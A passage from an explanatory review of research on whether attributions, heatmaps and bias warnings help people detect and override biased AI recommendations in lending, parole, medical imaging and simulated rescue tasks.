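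For example, suppose that half of all applicants are women and that 1% of applicants attended a women's college. Attending the college reveals the gender of everyone in that 1%, but its correlation with being a woman is only 0.10 because it provides almost no information about the other 99%. An analyst who looked only for high correlations would probably miss this proxy.

Sharma's test instead looks at the most revealing value, or range of values, of each feature. It flags a feature if the group's share among people with that value reaches a threshold:

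threshold = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants. B is the analyst's standard of evidence, which is how many times more common a value must be among group members than among everyone else for the test to flag it. With B set at 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the applicants and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. If the analyst used 95% for both, a value would have to be about 614 times more common in the smaller group to be flagged, and the test would miss most proxies for small minorities.

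When the lender has only estimates of people's race or sex, the estimated shares move closer to the group's overall share, which hides some proxies. Sharma recommends lowering the threshold to compensate. The analyst still has to choose B and decide which flagged features are acceptable. Credit scores, for instance, differ between demographic groups, but practitioners have generally agreed to use them. Sharma tested the method on synthetic and public data and did not study whether a list of flagged features helps a human overseer.

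*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) brings this kind of background knowledge into the explanation. The method identifies which features acted as unjustified proxies in a single decision. To judge whether the treatment was fair, it matches people from different groups who have the same "aptitude", meaning suitability for the task. An overseer would not have to remember which colleges are for women, but somebody would have to define aptitude without building the old bias into it. Sonna and Grastien demonstrate the method on examples from a German credit dataset.

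### Warning people directly in parole decisions

In *Raising User Awareness of Bias-Leakage via Proxies in AI Models*, Daish, Roach and Dix (2023) proposed showing decision-makers how bias reaches a model's output through proxies. In the later parole experiment, Daish and colleagues used a chart beside each recommendation to warn directly of ethnic bias. Each bar combined a feature's influence with its link to ethnicity, so an overseer would not need to know that link in advance.

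The 48 participants, all from the United States, were 12 Black men, 12 Black women, 12 white men and 12 white women. Each made parole decisions in three conditions, whose order varied: without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation and the chart. The researchers took criminal histories from a well-known set of US court records and assigned each history to Black and white candidates of both sexes, so ethnicity and sex were unrelated to criminal record in the profiles participants saw.

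Among candidates of each sex and ethnicity, the AI recommended parole for half of those who later reoffended and half of those who did not. It was therefore right half the time for every group, so its recommendations showed no ethnic bias and were no better than chance. A random number generator produced the contents of the charts, and warnings of high and low bias appeared equally often beside each type of recommendation. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a warning of bias, not whether they can detect bias in a real model or whether an accurate warning would help them decide which recommendations to reject.

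Daish and colleagues report that people became better at choosing whom to refuse parole, although overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. On average, 45% of the candidates people refused without AI had reoffended, compared with 53% when they saw AI recommendations and 63% when they also saw the chart.

The first of these figures, an average of 45%, is surprisingly low given 60% accuracy overall. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who is right more than half the time overall must also be right in more than half of their refusals. Participants who refused nobody may have been counted as 0%, which would lower the average. Fewer participants would refuse nobody with recommendations, and fewer still with the chart, because participants made more decisions in those conditions. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the number of decisions.

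The unequal numbers also affect the main fairness result. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates was 27 percentage points without AI, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the chart. Chance alone would produce a similar decline, as with the gaps between male and female candidates.

This happens because Daish and colleagues ignored the direction of each participant's gap, so that opposite biases would not cancel out. Random errors can't cancel out either, and they are larger when a participant makes fewer decisions. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that many common summaries of group disparities are statistically biased and can be misleading when some groups are small. Giving participants the same number of decisions in every condition would have removed this problem from the parole experiment.

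The effect on usability is clearer. On a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, participants rated the system 75.8 on average without AI, 72.8 with recommendations and 65.2 with the chart. The score with the chart was significantly lower than the other two.

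## Overriding single recommendations

Someone who recognises that an AI teammate is biased still has to decide which of its recommendations to reject. In a task with two possible answers, rejecting a recommendation fixes an error if the recommendation was wrong and creates one if it was right. A biased model usually gets many cases right, including cases from the group it disadvantages, so knowing about the bias is not enough to tell which recommendations to override.

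### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose an AI makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. If a person overrides 30 at random, about 6 of these will be wrong recommendations and 24 will be right ones. The person fixes 6 errors and creates 24, so accuracy falls from 80% to 62%:

| Overrides | Errors fixed | Errors created | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80% |
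| 30 at random | 6 | 24 | 62% |
| 30, including 15 of the errors | 15 | 15 | 80% |
| 30, including all 20 errors | 20 | 10 | 90% |

Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. This is hard to achieve when the AI is mostly right. Someone who rejects 15 of 20 wrong recommendations (75%) and only 15 of 80 right ones (19%) seems to have good judgement, but introduces as many errors as they correct, because there are four times as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

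Knowing about a model's bias improves a person's chances of overriding the right recommendations, though perhaps not by enough. Suppose a loan officer discovers that a model lowers every woman's score. The model has rejected 30 women, of whom 12 (40%) would have repaid and 18 would not. If the officer accepts all 30, this fixes 12 errors and creates 18. The parity ratio rises, but the officer makes six more wrong decisions than the model did.

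The officer may still prefer this result, because turning away a woman who would have repaid may be worse than making a bad loan. Here, accepting all 30 is worthwhile if a wrongful rejection is more than one and a half times as bad as a bad loan. In general, if fixing one error is worth as much as avoiding k new ones, overrides are worthwhile when the share that reverse wrong recommendations is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + k).

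### Teachers and professors

Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether attributions help people override the right recommendations. They recruited 600 lay people online and asked each to decide whether 14 short biographies described professors or teachers. Companies that search for job candidates online make similar guesses, and a professor mistaken for a teacher may never hear about a suitable job. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

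Every biography came with an AI recommendation. A third of the participants saw nothing else, while the others also saw LIME highlights on the words that had most influenced the recommendation. The researchers trained two logistic regressions that had no words in common. One used task-relevant words, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The two models made identical recommendations for the 14 biographies, so the experiment isolated the effect of the highlighted words:

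| Person | True occupation | AI recommendation | Number of biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Teacher | Teacher | 3 |
| Woman | Professor | Teacher | 3 |
| Woman | Professor | Professor | 1 |
| Man | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| Man | Teacher | Professor | 3 |
| Man | Professor | Professor | 3 |

The AI was right about eight people and wrong about six, and all six errors matched the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 57%. The next table compares the three groups of participants. Its second row, derived from the accuracy figures, shows how many errors the average participant fixed minus how many they created.

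| | No highlights | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Errors fixed minus errors created | +0.33 | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| Fairness rating (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

Random overrides would have created more errors than they fixed, because most of the recommendations were right. Participants did a little better than chance, so they had some ability to spot wrong recommendations, but neither kind of highlight improved the ratio of errors fixed to errors created. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

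Highlighting gendered words rather than task-relevant words raised the rate at which people overrode the AI by 4.5 percentage points, or about two extra overrides for every three participants, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. Participants overrode both right and wrong recommendations more often. Those who saw gendered words also overrode significantly more right recommendations than those who saw no highlights.

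People who saw gendered words rated the AI a point less fair than people who saw task-relevant ones, although both models had made the same stereotyped errors. Participants who gave the lowest fairness rating overrode about seven of the AI's 14 recommendations (52%), while those who gave the highest overrode about four (31%). Participants who gave lower ratings corrected more of the AI's errors but also introduced more new ones, so they were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. Participants rated fairness after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect how often they had disagreed with the AI.

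Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the errors fell on different people. On its own, the AI would have called three of the four women professors teachers, but none of the three men. Participants who saw no highlights mistook women professors for teachers 41.3% of the time and men 21.9% of the time, a gap of 19.3 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures. When gendered words were highlighted, the gap fell to 9.7 points because participants made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. When task-relevant words were highlighted, the gap widened. Participants also mistook more teachers for professors, especially male teachers, which widened the gender gap in that error too.

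With gendered words, the gap in error rates between men and women narrowed, partly because participants now mistook some male professors for teachers. Accuracy did not improve, but a regulator who compares only the two error rates would count the result as an improvement. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a fairer result comes from better detection of wrong recommendations or only from a shift in whom the errors affect.

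In the loan experiment, by contrast, charts that showed gender led people to accept fewer women. The two tasks differ in too many ways to say why. In the biographies experiment, each participant saw only one kind of highlight, and the AI was wrong 43% of the time. Someone overseeing a real model would probably see a mixture of gendered and task-relevant words highlighted, and fewer errors.

### Explanations make advice more persuasive

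Before the biographies experiment, many studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the recent studies they reviewed, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. When the AI is this much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when to disagree.

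Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions right. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted text for reviews and a short written argument for test questions.

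People judged beer reviews correctly 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the evidence for the recommended answer was also highlighted. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong, which raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Highlights that one of the researchers chose by hand produced no significant gain over those from LIME.

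Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with low-confidence recommendations, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. One possible reason is that most of these recommendations were still right. In each set of 50 reviews, the 25 recommendations with the lowest confidence included seven of the AI's eight errors, so a warning about them was justified, but the other 18 were correct. People who cannot tell which ones are wrong will lose accuracy by overriding them.

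A person who estimates a number can move partway towards the AI's answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. Their 421 participants each estimated 12 house prices from six features, then revised the estimates after seeing the AI's. Four of the features were familiar, such as living area and year built. The researchers disguised the other two as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values, so people could make little use of them.

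One AI used all six features and the other used only the familiar four. The researchers added noise to the first so that the two were about equally accurate. The first AI had more to offer a human partner because it could use information that people could not. Guo and colleagues define this complementary value as follows:

complementary value = best possible result with the person's estimate and the AI's − best possible result with the person's estimate alone

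They then used the Shapley formula to divide this value among the features, just as SHAP divides the prediction itself. This required people's unaided estimates, which they had collected from other participants. They displayed the result as a normal SHAP table, highlighting the features through which the AI added the most to what people could work out for themselves.

The next table shows how much the AI's help reduced people's average error, in percentage points:

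| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with complementary highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI with four familiar features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

SHAP alone made almost no difference to people's errors, but it tended to draw their final estimates towards the AI's. With the first AI, people's final estimates differed from the AI's by an average of 21% of the sale price with SHAP and 23% without any explanation. With the second AI, the figures were 20% and 26%. A few very large differences inflate these averages, so the smaller effect, seen with the first AI, is uncertain.

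The highlights significantly improved people's estimates with the first AI. With the second, which had less to add, people improved less with the highlights than without them. Guo and colleagues built this difference between the AIs into the experiment, which they call a proof of concept. Although the experiment did not involve bias against people, it does show a limitation of ordinary attributions. A SHAP chart shows what moved the AI's estimate, but a person deciding how far to follow the AI also needs to know what that estimate adds to their own knowledge.

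People may also ignore useful advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. By their measure, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, people's initial judgements about 15%, and their final judgements, made after seeing the AI's prediction, only about 30%.

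### When human correction is biased

A biased AI can lead people both to reject its good advice and to adopt its bias. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking 46 people in the UK to decide from ten symptoms whether fictional patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants diagnosed 60 patients with the help of one AI and 60 with another, giving a diagnosis for each patient before and after seeing the AI's advice.

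One AI had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other had learned from data in which dengue cases far outnumbered the others (class imbalance), so it diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers selected patients so that each AI was right half the time. The AIs therefore made the same number of errors, but in different patterns.

When participants' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right answer 55% of the time with the balanced AI, but only 12% with the unbalanced one. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced AI and 75% with the unbalanced one. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants detected the unbalanced AI's systematic error and stopped relying on it.

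A more charitable explanation may be that participants doubted diagnoses of dengue because they had read that it was very rare in Europe. Anyone who did so had good reason, but lost points because even the balanced set of patients contained the three diseases in equal proportions.

Despite their resistance, participants moved towards the AI's bias. Advice from the balanced AI lowered the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold by 21%, while advice from the unbalanced AI raised those odds by about 58%. With the unbalanced AI, participants also chose dengue more often as the session went on, including in the choices they made before seeing its advice. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the AI's bias reinforcing base-rate neglect, the tendency to underweight how common something is.

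The sample was small, this part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants saw no attributions. But if the pattern holds more widely, an overseer's first judgement gradually becomes a less independent check on the AI.

People's corrections may also depend on whether they believe a person or an AI made the mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each review one piece of student work that had received 5 out of 10. Some saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had. Every teacher also saw a list labelling each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair mark was easy to work out.

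The main measure was the distance between the fair mark and the mark the teacher chose:

| Original mark | Supposedly from a colleague | Supposedly from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Three points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When teachers believed an AI had given a mark that was too low, they corrected it less fully. The simple averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% difference from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and background. Believing that an AI had given the mark made no significant difference to how teachers corrected marks that were too high. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes people as less likely to correct mistakes they attribute to AI, but the experiment supports this only for marks that were too low.

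If an AI graded one group of students too harshly, teachers might do less to correct the grades than if a colleague had given them. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although it is less certain that these groups differ from other teachers. An organisation that chose its most technically confident staff to oversee an AI would not necessarily get better oversight.

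The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the harsh AI was competent, but they also report that teachers generally rated the AI's ability below a colleague's. Teachers answered the questions about the AI after choosing a mark, so their answers may partly justify a decision they had already made.

### Reasons that a person can check

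Attributions are most likely to improve overrides when a person can check the AI's reasons against the facts. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets someone verify the AI's answer, and that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes this easy.

The rescue agent's chart helps the supervisor find a fact worth checking and work out how much depends on it. The agent gives victim A a score of 4.0 and victim B 5.0, and the bars show that A loses points for being over 70. If the supervisor can see on the robot's camera that A is about 40, the age in the agent's data is wrong. With the right age, A's score would be 6.0, and the agent would go to A first.

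Bansal and colleagues' results on book reviews provide some support for this idea. When the AI was wrong about a review, highlighting the evidence for its answer raised people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people working alone classified most of these reviews correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have noticed the AI's clear mistakes and learned to rely on it less, though they say other differences between the tasks also need study. But people don't always use the facts they have. The Greek teachers could see which answers were correct, and their marks were still well over a point away from the fair mark on average.

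A biased reason is harder to use in this way. If a loan chart has a red bar beside "female", the officer can confirm that the applicant is a woman, but not whether she would repay. The officer needs to know whether the recommendation would change without the penalty. If the rule simply adds up its inputs, the officer can find out by subtracting the bar's value from the total.

The loan officer could use the same calculation to choose among the 30 rejected women. Suppose the model would accept 15 of them without the gender penalty, and 10 of those 15 would repay. Accepting only those 15 would fix 10 errors and create 5, whereas accepting all 30 would fix 12 and create 18. The calculation does not prove that any particular woman will repay, but it lets the officer keep the rejections that the model would have made without the penalty.

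A tool that lets people do such calculations may not be enough. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) let participants change a case's details and see how the AI's prediction changed. The tasks were to predict whether defendants would reoffend and to identify people's professions from biographies. Interactive explanations did not make decisions more accurate, although they led people predicting reoffending to find the AI's help more useful. With these explanations, people doing that task were also more likely to fixate on features such as age and race, less likely to identify the features that mattered most to the model, and more often wrong when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tool may have reinforced people's existing biases.

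Predicting reoffending is also a task whose answer nobody can check at the time. Whether a defendant reoffends or a borrower repays depends on later events, whereas anyone can reread a book review. The officer can only ask whether an override was reasonable given what was known at the time. Fok distinguishes judging a person's strategy in this way from the usual practice of judging the outcome.

In such tasks, people may contribute more when a case differs from those the AI was trained on. Liu and colleagues created these cases by, for example, training an AI on older defendants and testing it on younger ones. When predicting reoffending, participants accepted the AI's wrong predictions less often for cases unfamiliar to the AI than for familiar ones. People and AI together occasionally did slightly better than the AI alone on the unfamiliar cases. An overseer may therefore benefit from a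 warning that the AI's training data included few similar cases, and an attribution chart does not provide this warning.

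## Clinicians and heatmaps on medical images

A loan chart names its features, so an officer who sees a long bar beside "female" knows that the model used the applicant's sex. The features of a medical image are pixels, which mean nothing individually, so attribution methods produce a heatmap, a layer of colour over the image that is brightest where the pixels affected the output most. The clinician has to infer the decision rule from where the colour appears.

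### What a heatmap leaves out

Grad-CAM, a gradient method, is the kind of heatmap that researchers have tested most often with clinicians. It works on convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map responds to a certain visual pattern and records how strongly that pattern is present in each part of the image. Grad-CAM first gives every map a weight, which is the average gradient of the output over all positions in the map. It then combines the maps:

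heat at a position = sum over all maps of (weight × value at that position), or 0 if the sum is negative

Software stretches the resulting grid over the image. In one common design, the grid is 7 by 7 and the image is 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

The sum doesn't show which patterns contributed to it. Suppose one feature map responds to thin bone, which is a sign of age, and another responds to fractures, which are a sign of injury. Both have a value of 4 at a patient's collarbone. A model that gives thin bone a weight of 0.5 and fractures a weight of 0 produces a heat of 2.0 there, and so does a model with the weights reversed.

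*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes the same problem in classifiers of bird species. Heatmaps for different species look almost identical because they usually highlight the head or upper body, and they do not show whether the colour, texture or shape of a body part led to the decision. The paper proposes making separate heatmaps for individual patterns that the network detects and showing example images that contain each pattern.

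Named features are much easier to judge than patches of colour on a heatmap. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted intensive care deaths from hospital records, in which a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. Anyone who reads "priest's visit" can see that the model would fail if visiting habits changed. Clinicians also cannot subtract a patch of colour from the score, as a loan officer can subtract the gender bar, because Grad-CAM values do not add up to the output.

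### Heatmaps in the hands of researchers

Heatmaps can still provide useful evidence of bias when someone follows them up. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* examined why AI that outlines the heart on MRI scans works less well for some racial groups than for others. The researchers trained networks that identified a patient's race from a single scan with very high accuracy. Grad-CAM heatmaps were brightest outside the heart, in the fat under the skin and in image artefacts.

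To test this, the researchers removed the heart from the scans, and accuracy stayed high. It was lower when they cropped the scans tightly around the heart. The racial differences therefore lay mostly outside the organ the AI was supposed to outline. Gichoya and colleagues had run a similar check on chest X-rays and found that covering the highlighted regions made networks worse at identifying race.

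These researchers already suspected a racial bias and had many scans they could alter, whereas a clinician usually has one patient's image and no way to rerun the model.

### The JAMA trial

In a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians could review it. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states, all of whom treated hospital patients, took part in an online survey. The researchers assigned 226 to see AI predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see predictions alone.

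Participants read up to nine vignettes (short case descriptions) about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each a cause. According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes had no AI predictions and measured baseline accuracy, the next six included AI predictions, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

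The AI gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. In three of its six vignettes, all the scores came from a standard model, which the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate. In the other three, the score for one disease came from a deliberately biased model. trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the three biases:

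| Disease | The biased model always gave a high score if |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | the patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | the patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
| COPD | the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray |

Each clinician encountered only one of these biases and did not know which kind of model they were seeing. The heatmap group saw a Grad-CAM heatmap with every score above 50.

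The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces two of the heatmaps. The standard model's heatmap highlights one lung of a patient with pneumonia. The biased model's heatmap highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient without pneumonia. The researchers had trained the biased model to predict age but presented its output as a pneumonia score. It used features such as bone density, which tends to fall with age. To work out the bias, a clinician had to notice that the colour lay on bone, guess that the model was using bone density, and connect bone density with age. The X-ray filter was harder still to identify because it altered the whole image, so highlighting a location could not reveal it.

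The results were:

| AI predictions | Accuracy | Change from baseline (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine judgements, three for each of three vignettes, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. Only three of the nine concerned the disease with the biased score. If accuracy on the other six did not change, accuracy on that disease fell by about 34 points. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have, as expected from models that predicted disease too often.

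Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but this was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps could have undone more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. With the standard model, clinicians who had heatmaps also gained 1.5 points more than those without. If heatmaps had exposed the bias, they should have helped far more with the biased model than with the standard one.

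### Why the heatmaps did so little

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the clinicians in the trial did not know that an AI system can be systematically biased for or against particular groups of patients, and only 31.6% had used clinical decision support tools before. Someone who doesn't know that a model can pick up a patient's age has little reason to wonder why the collarbones are yellow on a heatmap. More clinicians have probably heard of AI bias since then. The trial did not randomly assign anyone to training in heatmaps, so it cannot show whether training would have helped.

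Experience with medical images does not seem to be enough for people to catch an AI's mistakes with heatmaps. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical information, did not make them rely less on incorrect AI suggestions. The experimenters had drawn these explanations by hand, so a flaw in the attribution method could not have caused this result.

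Another possible reason is that the heatmaps looked plausible. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that heatmaps can increase misplaced trust when they happen to agree with clinical intuition. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this by using models that focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought the explanations were obvious and expected participants to notice them. Plausibility is therefore a weaker explanation here, but still a possible one. Bones and lungs overlap on a chest X-ray, and a busy reader may see only that the colour is on the chest. In practice, a bias could be much harder to see. For example, if a model estimated age from the lungs themselves, its heatmap would highlight the lungs, where a clinician would expect it to.

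The clinicians also saw too few cases to find a pattern, with at most three biased predictions mixed in with standard ones. This could easily explain a failure to work out that the model was using age. It explains less convincingly why they accepted the predictions, because a pneumonia score based on collarbones is suspicious even in a single case.

Some clinicians may have given the heatmaps little attention. In an eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues cite, doctors did not look more at explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

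The trial separates the effect of the predictions from the effect of the heatmaps, but it can't distinguish between these reasons. That would take more groups of clinicians, such as one with training, one with many more cases, and one given a sentence like "this score relies on bone density, which is a sign of age". If the sentence helped where the heatmap had not, the clinicians' difficulty would be in inferring the rule from a location. Similarly, participants in the loan experiment became much more likely to recognise the bias after they learned which colleges were for women.

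The survey was also easier than hospital work in that clinicians could take their time. In an editorial that AuntMinnieEurope quotes, Khera and colleagues expected the usual time pressures to make such errors worse.

### A review of 51 studies

Ud Din and colleagues searched for every study up to November 2025 in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. They found 51, with 861 clinicians in total and a median of only 10 per study. Attribution methods appeared in 37 of the studies, and Grad-CAM alone in 20. The next table shows the direction of the results for four of the outcomes:

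| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong AI predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row is the most relevant to bias, and it has the fewest studies and the least favourable results.

The row for diagnostic decisions probably makes explanations look better than they are, because some of the improvement comes from the AI's predictions. For example, the review counts a study of 35 neurosurgeons grading brain tumours as positive because their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. But the predictions alone had raised it to 87.7%, and the further gain from heatmaps was not significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the heatmaps, 31% changed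 for the worse.

That study is one of eight that Ud Din and colleagues rated as having a low risk of bias, meaning in this case a low risk of misleading results. To qualify, a study needed at least 20 evaluators and had to meet at least four of five quality criteria:

| Participants | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 118 people without medical expertise | Altered images that would change the prediction, or heatmaps | Altered images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction |
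| 97 clinicians | Grad-CAM | High ratings for understanding and trust |
| 46 clinicians, fetal ultrasound | Anatomical landmarks and image quality | Mostly rated useful |
| 45 emergency physicians, COVID-19 | Grad-CAM during routine care | No change in diagnoses |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain tumours | Heatmaps | No significant gain over predictions alone |
| 31 geneticists, photographs of faces | Heatmaps and information on syndromes | High satisfaction |
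| 28 clinicians, breast cancer | Increasingly detailed explanations | Lower accuracy and understanding |
| 27 ophthalmologists | Six kinds of AI output | People often overestimated their own understanding |

The favourable results for heatmaps come from questionnaires. In the three studies that measured diagnoses, heatmaps or more detailed explanations made no significant difference or did harm. The ophthalmologists' results suggest that questionnaires and diagnoses disagree because people who overestimate their understanding also rate explanations too highly.

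Ud Din and colleagues consider two alternatives more promising than heatmaps. Example-based explanations show similar cases or altered images, and concept-based explanations name things that clinicians recognise, such as anatomical landmarks, which heatmaps don't do. For prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, mainly because the heatmaps highlighted the wrong places, while seven radiologists in another study responded well to an interactive concept-based system.

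There is still little evidence for these alternatives. The best study of altered images used people without medical expertise and did not test whether they could detect a biased model. The two studies that found protection against wrong predictions were small. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis to 10 clinicians, and the other showed similar past cases to 16. When Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for the other answer for a much larger group of lay people, accuracy did not significantly improve.

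The review does not include the JAMA trial, which had 457 clinicians, more than half as many as all 51 reviewed studies combined. Ud Din and colleagues also report that the field has no randomised controlled trials, but the JAMA trial is one. Including it would have strengthened their conclusion that heatmaps do little to protect clinicians from wrong predictions.

### When the AI gets steadily worse

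A clinician might notice that something is wrong with an AI from its bad answers alone, without reading any attributions. A randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026 tested this with 48 physicians who classified heart sounds. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% (summarised in Neely, 2026, *A human in the loop is not a control*).

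Only 12.5% of the physicians, or six people, volunteered that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said so.

In the final stage every AI answer was wrong, so physicians could be right only by disagreeing with the AI. Their accuracy of 58% means they rejected most of the wrong answers, even though few of them reported a decline. People can apparently correct many individual errors without concluding that the system is faulty. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that stage, which could have confused physicians even without the AI and may explain part of the fall in accuracy.

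One group had to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, which is often proposed as a way to reduce automation bias. This group did not perform better overall, and in the final stage it was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The study included only 48 physicians, so this difference could be due to chance.

The study tested whether people notice an AI's failure and did not test whether they can read attributions. Its AI also became worse for every case. A biased model may fail only for patients over 80 and stay reliable for most others, which gives a clinician fewer errors to notice. Neely suggests that organisations insert known errors into the cases people review and measure how many the reviewers catch. To test whether reviewers catch bias, an organisation would have to concentrate those errors in one group of patients.

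## Supervising an agent during a shared task

The supervisor of a rescue robot has to read its explanation while the fire spreads, whereas the physicians who classified heart sounds could finish one case before the next began. Supervisors often have their own work to do, which leaves them less attention for the explanation. They may also learn very late whether the robot was right. If it leaves an older victim until last, the harm may become apparent only at the end of the mission, when many other decisions could equally have caused it.

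### The firefighting experiment

Verhagen and colleagues studied this kind of supervision with their simulated rescue robot. They recruited 72 people from their university and personal contacts, 68 of them under 35. Each participant supervised two robots, one after the other, in two burning buildings. A session lasted up to 15 minutes, and a counter showed the simulated time left before the building collapsed, starting at 150 minutes. Participants followed the robot on a map, read its messages and made the decisions it handed to them. They could also take decisions from the robot or hand them back. Some choices had delayed effects. For example, if the robot put out a fire first, falling iron sometimes blocked the exit later.

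The robots decided who should handle each decision by predicting how morally sensitive it was, on a scale from 0 to 6. For the decision whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim, the prediction was:

M = 6.47 − 0.050 × R − 1.91 × (low temperature) − 0.48 × (small distance)

R is the number of minutes until the building collapses. "Low temperature" is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, and "small distance" is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. Otherwise they are 0. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a small distance, the sensitivity is 6.47 − 2.00 − 0 − 0.48 = 3.99.

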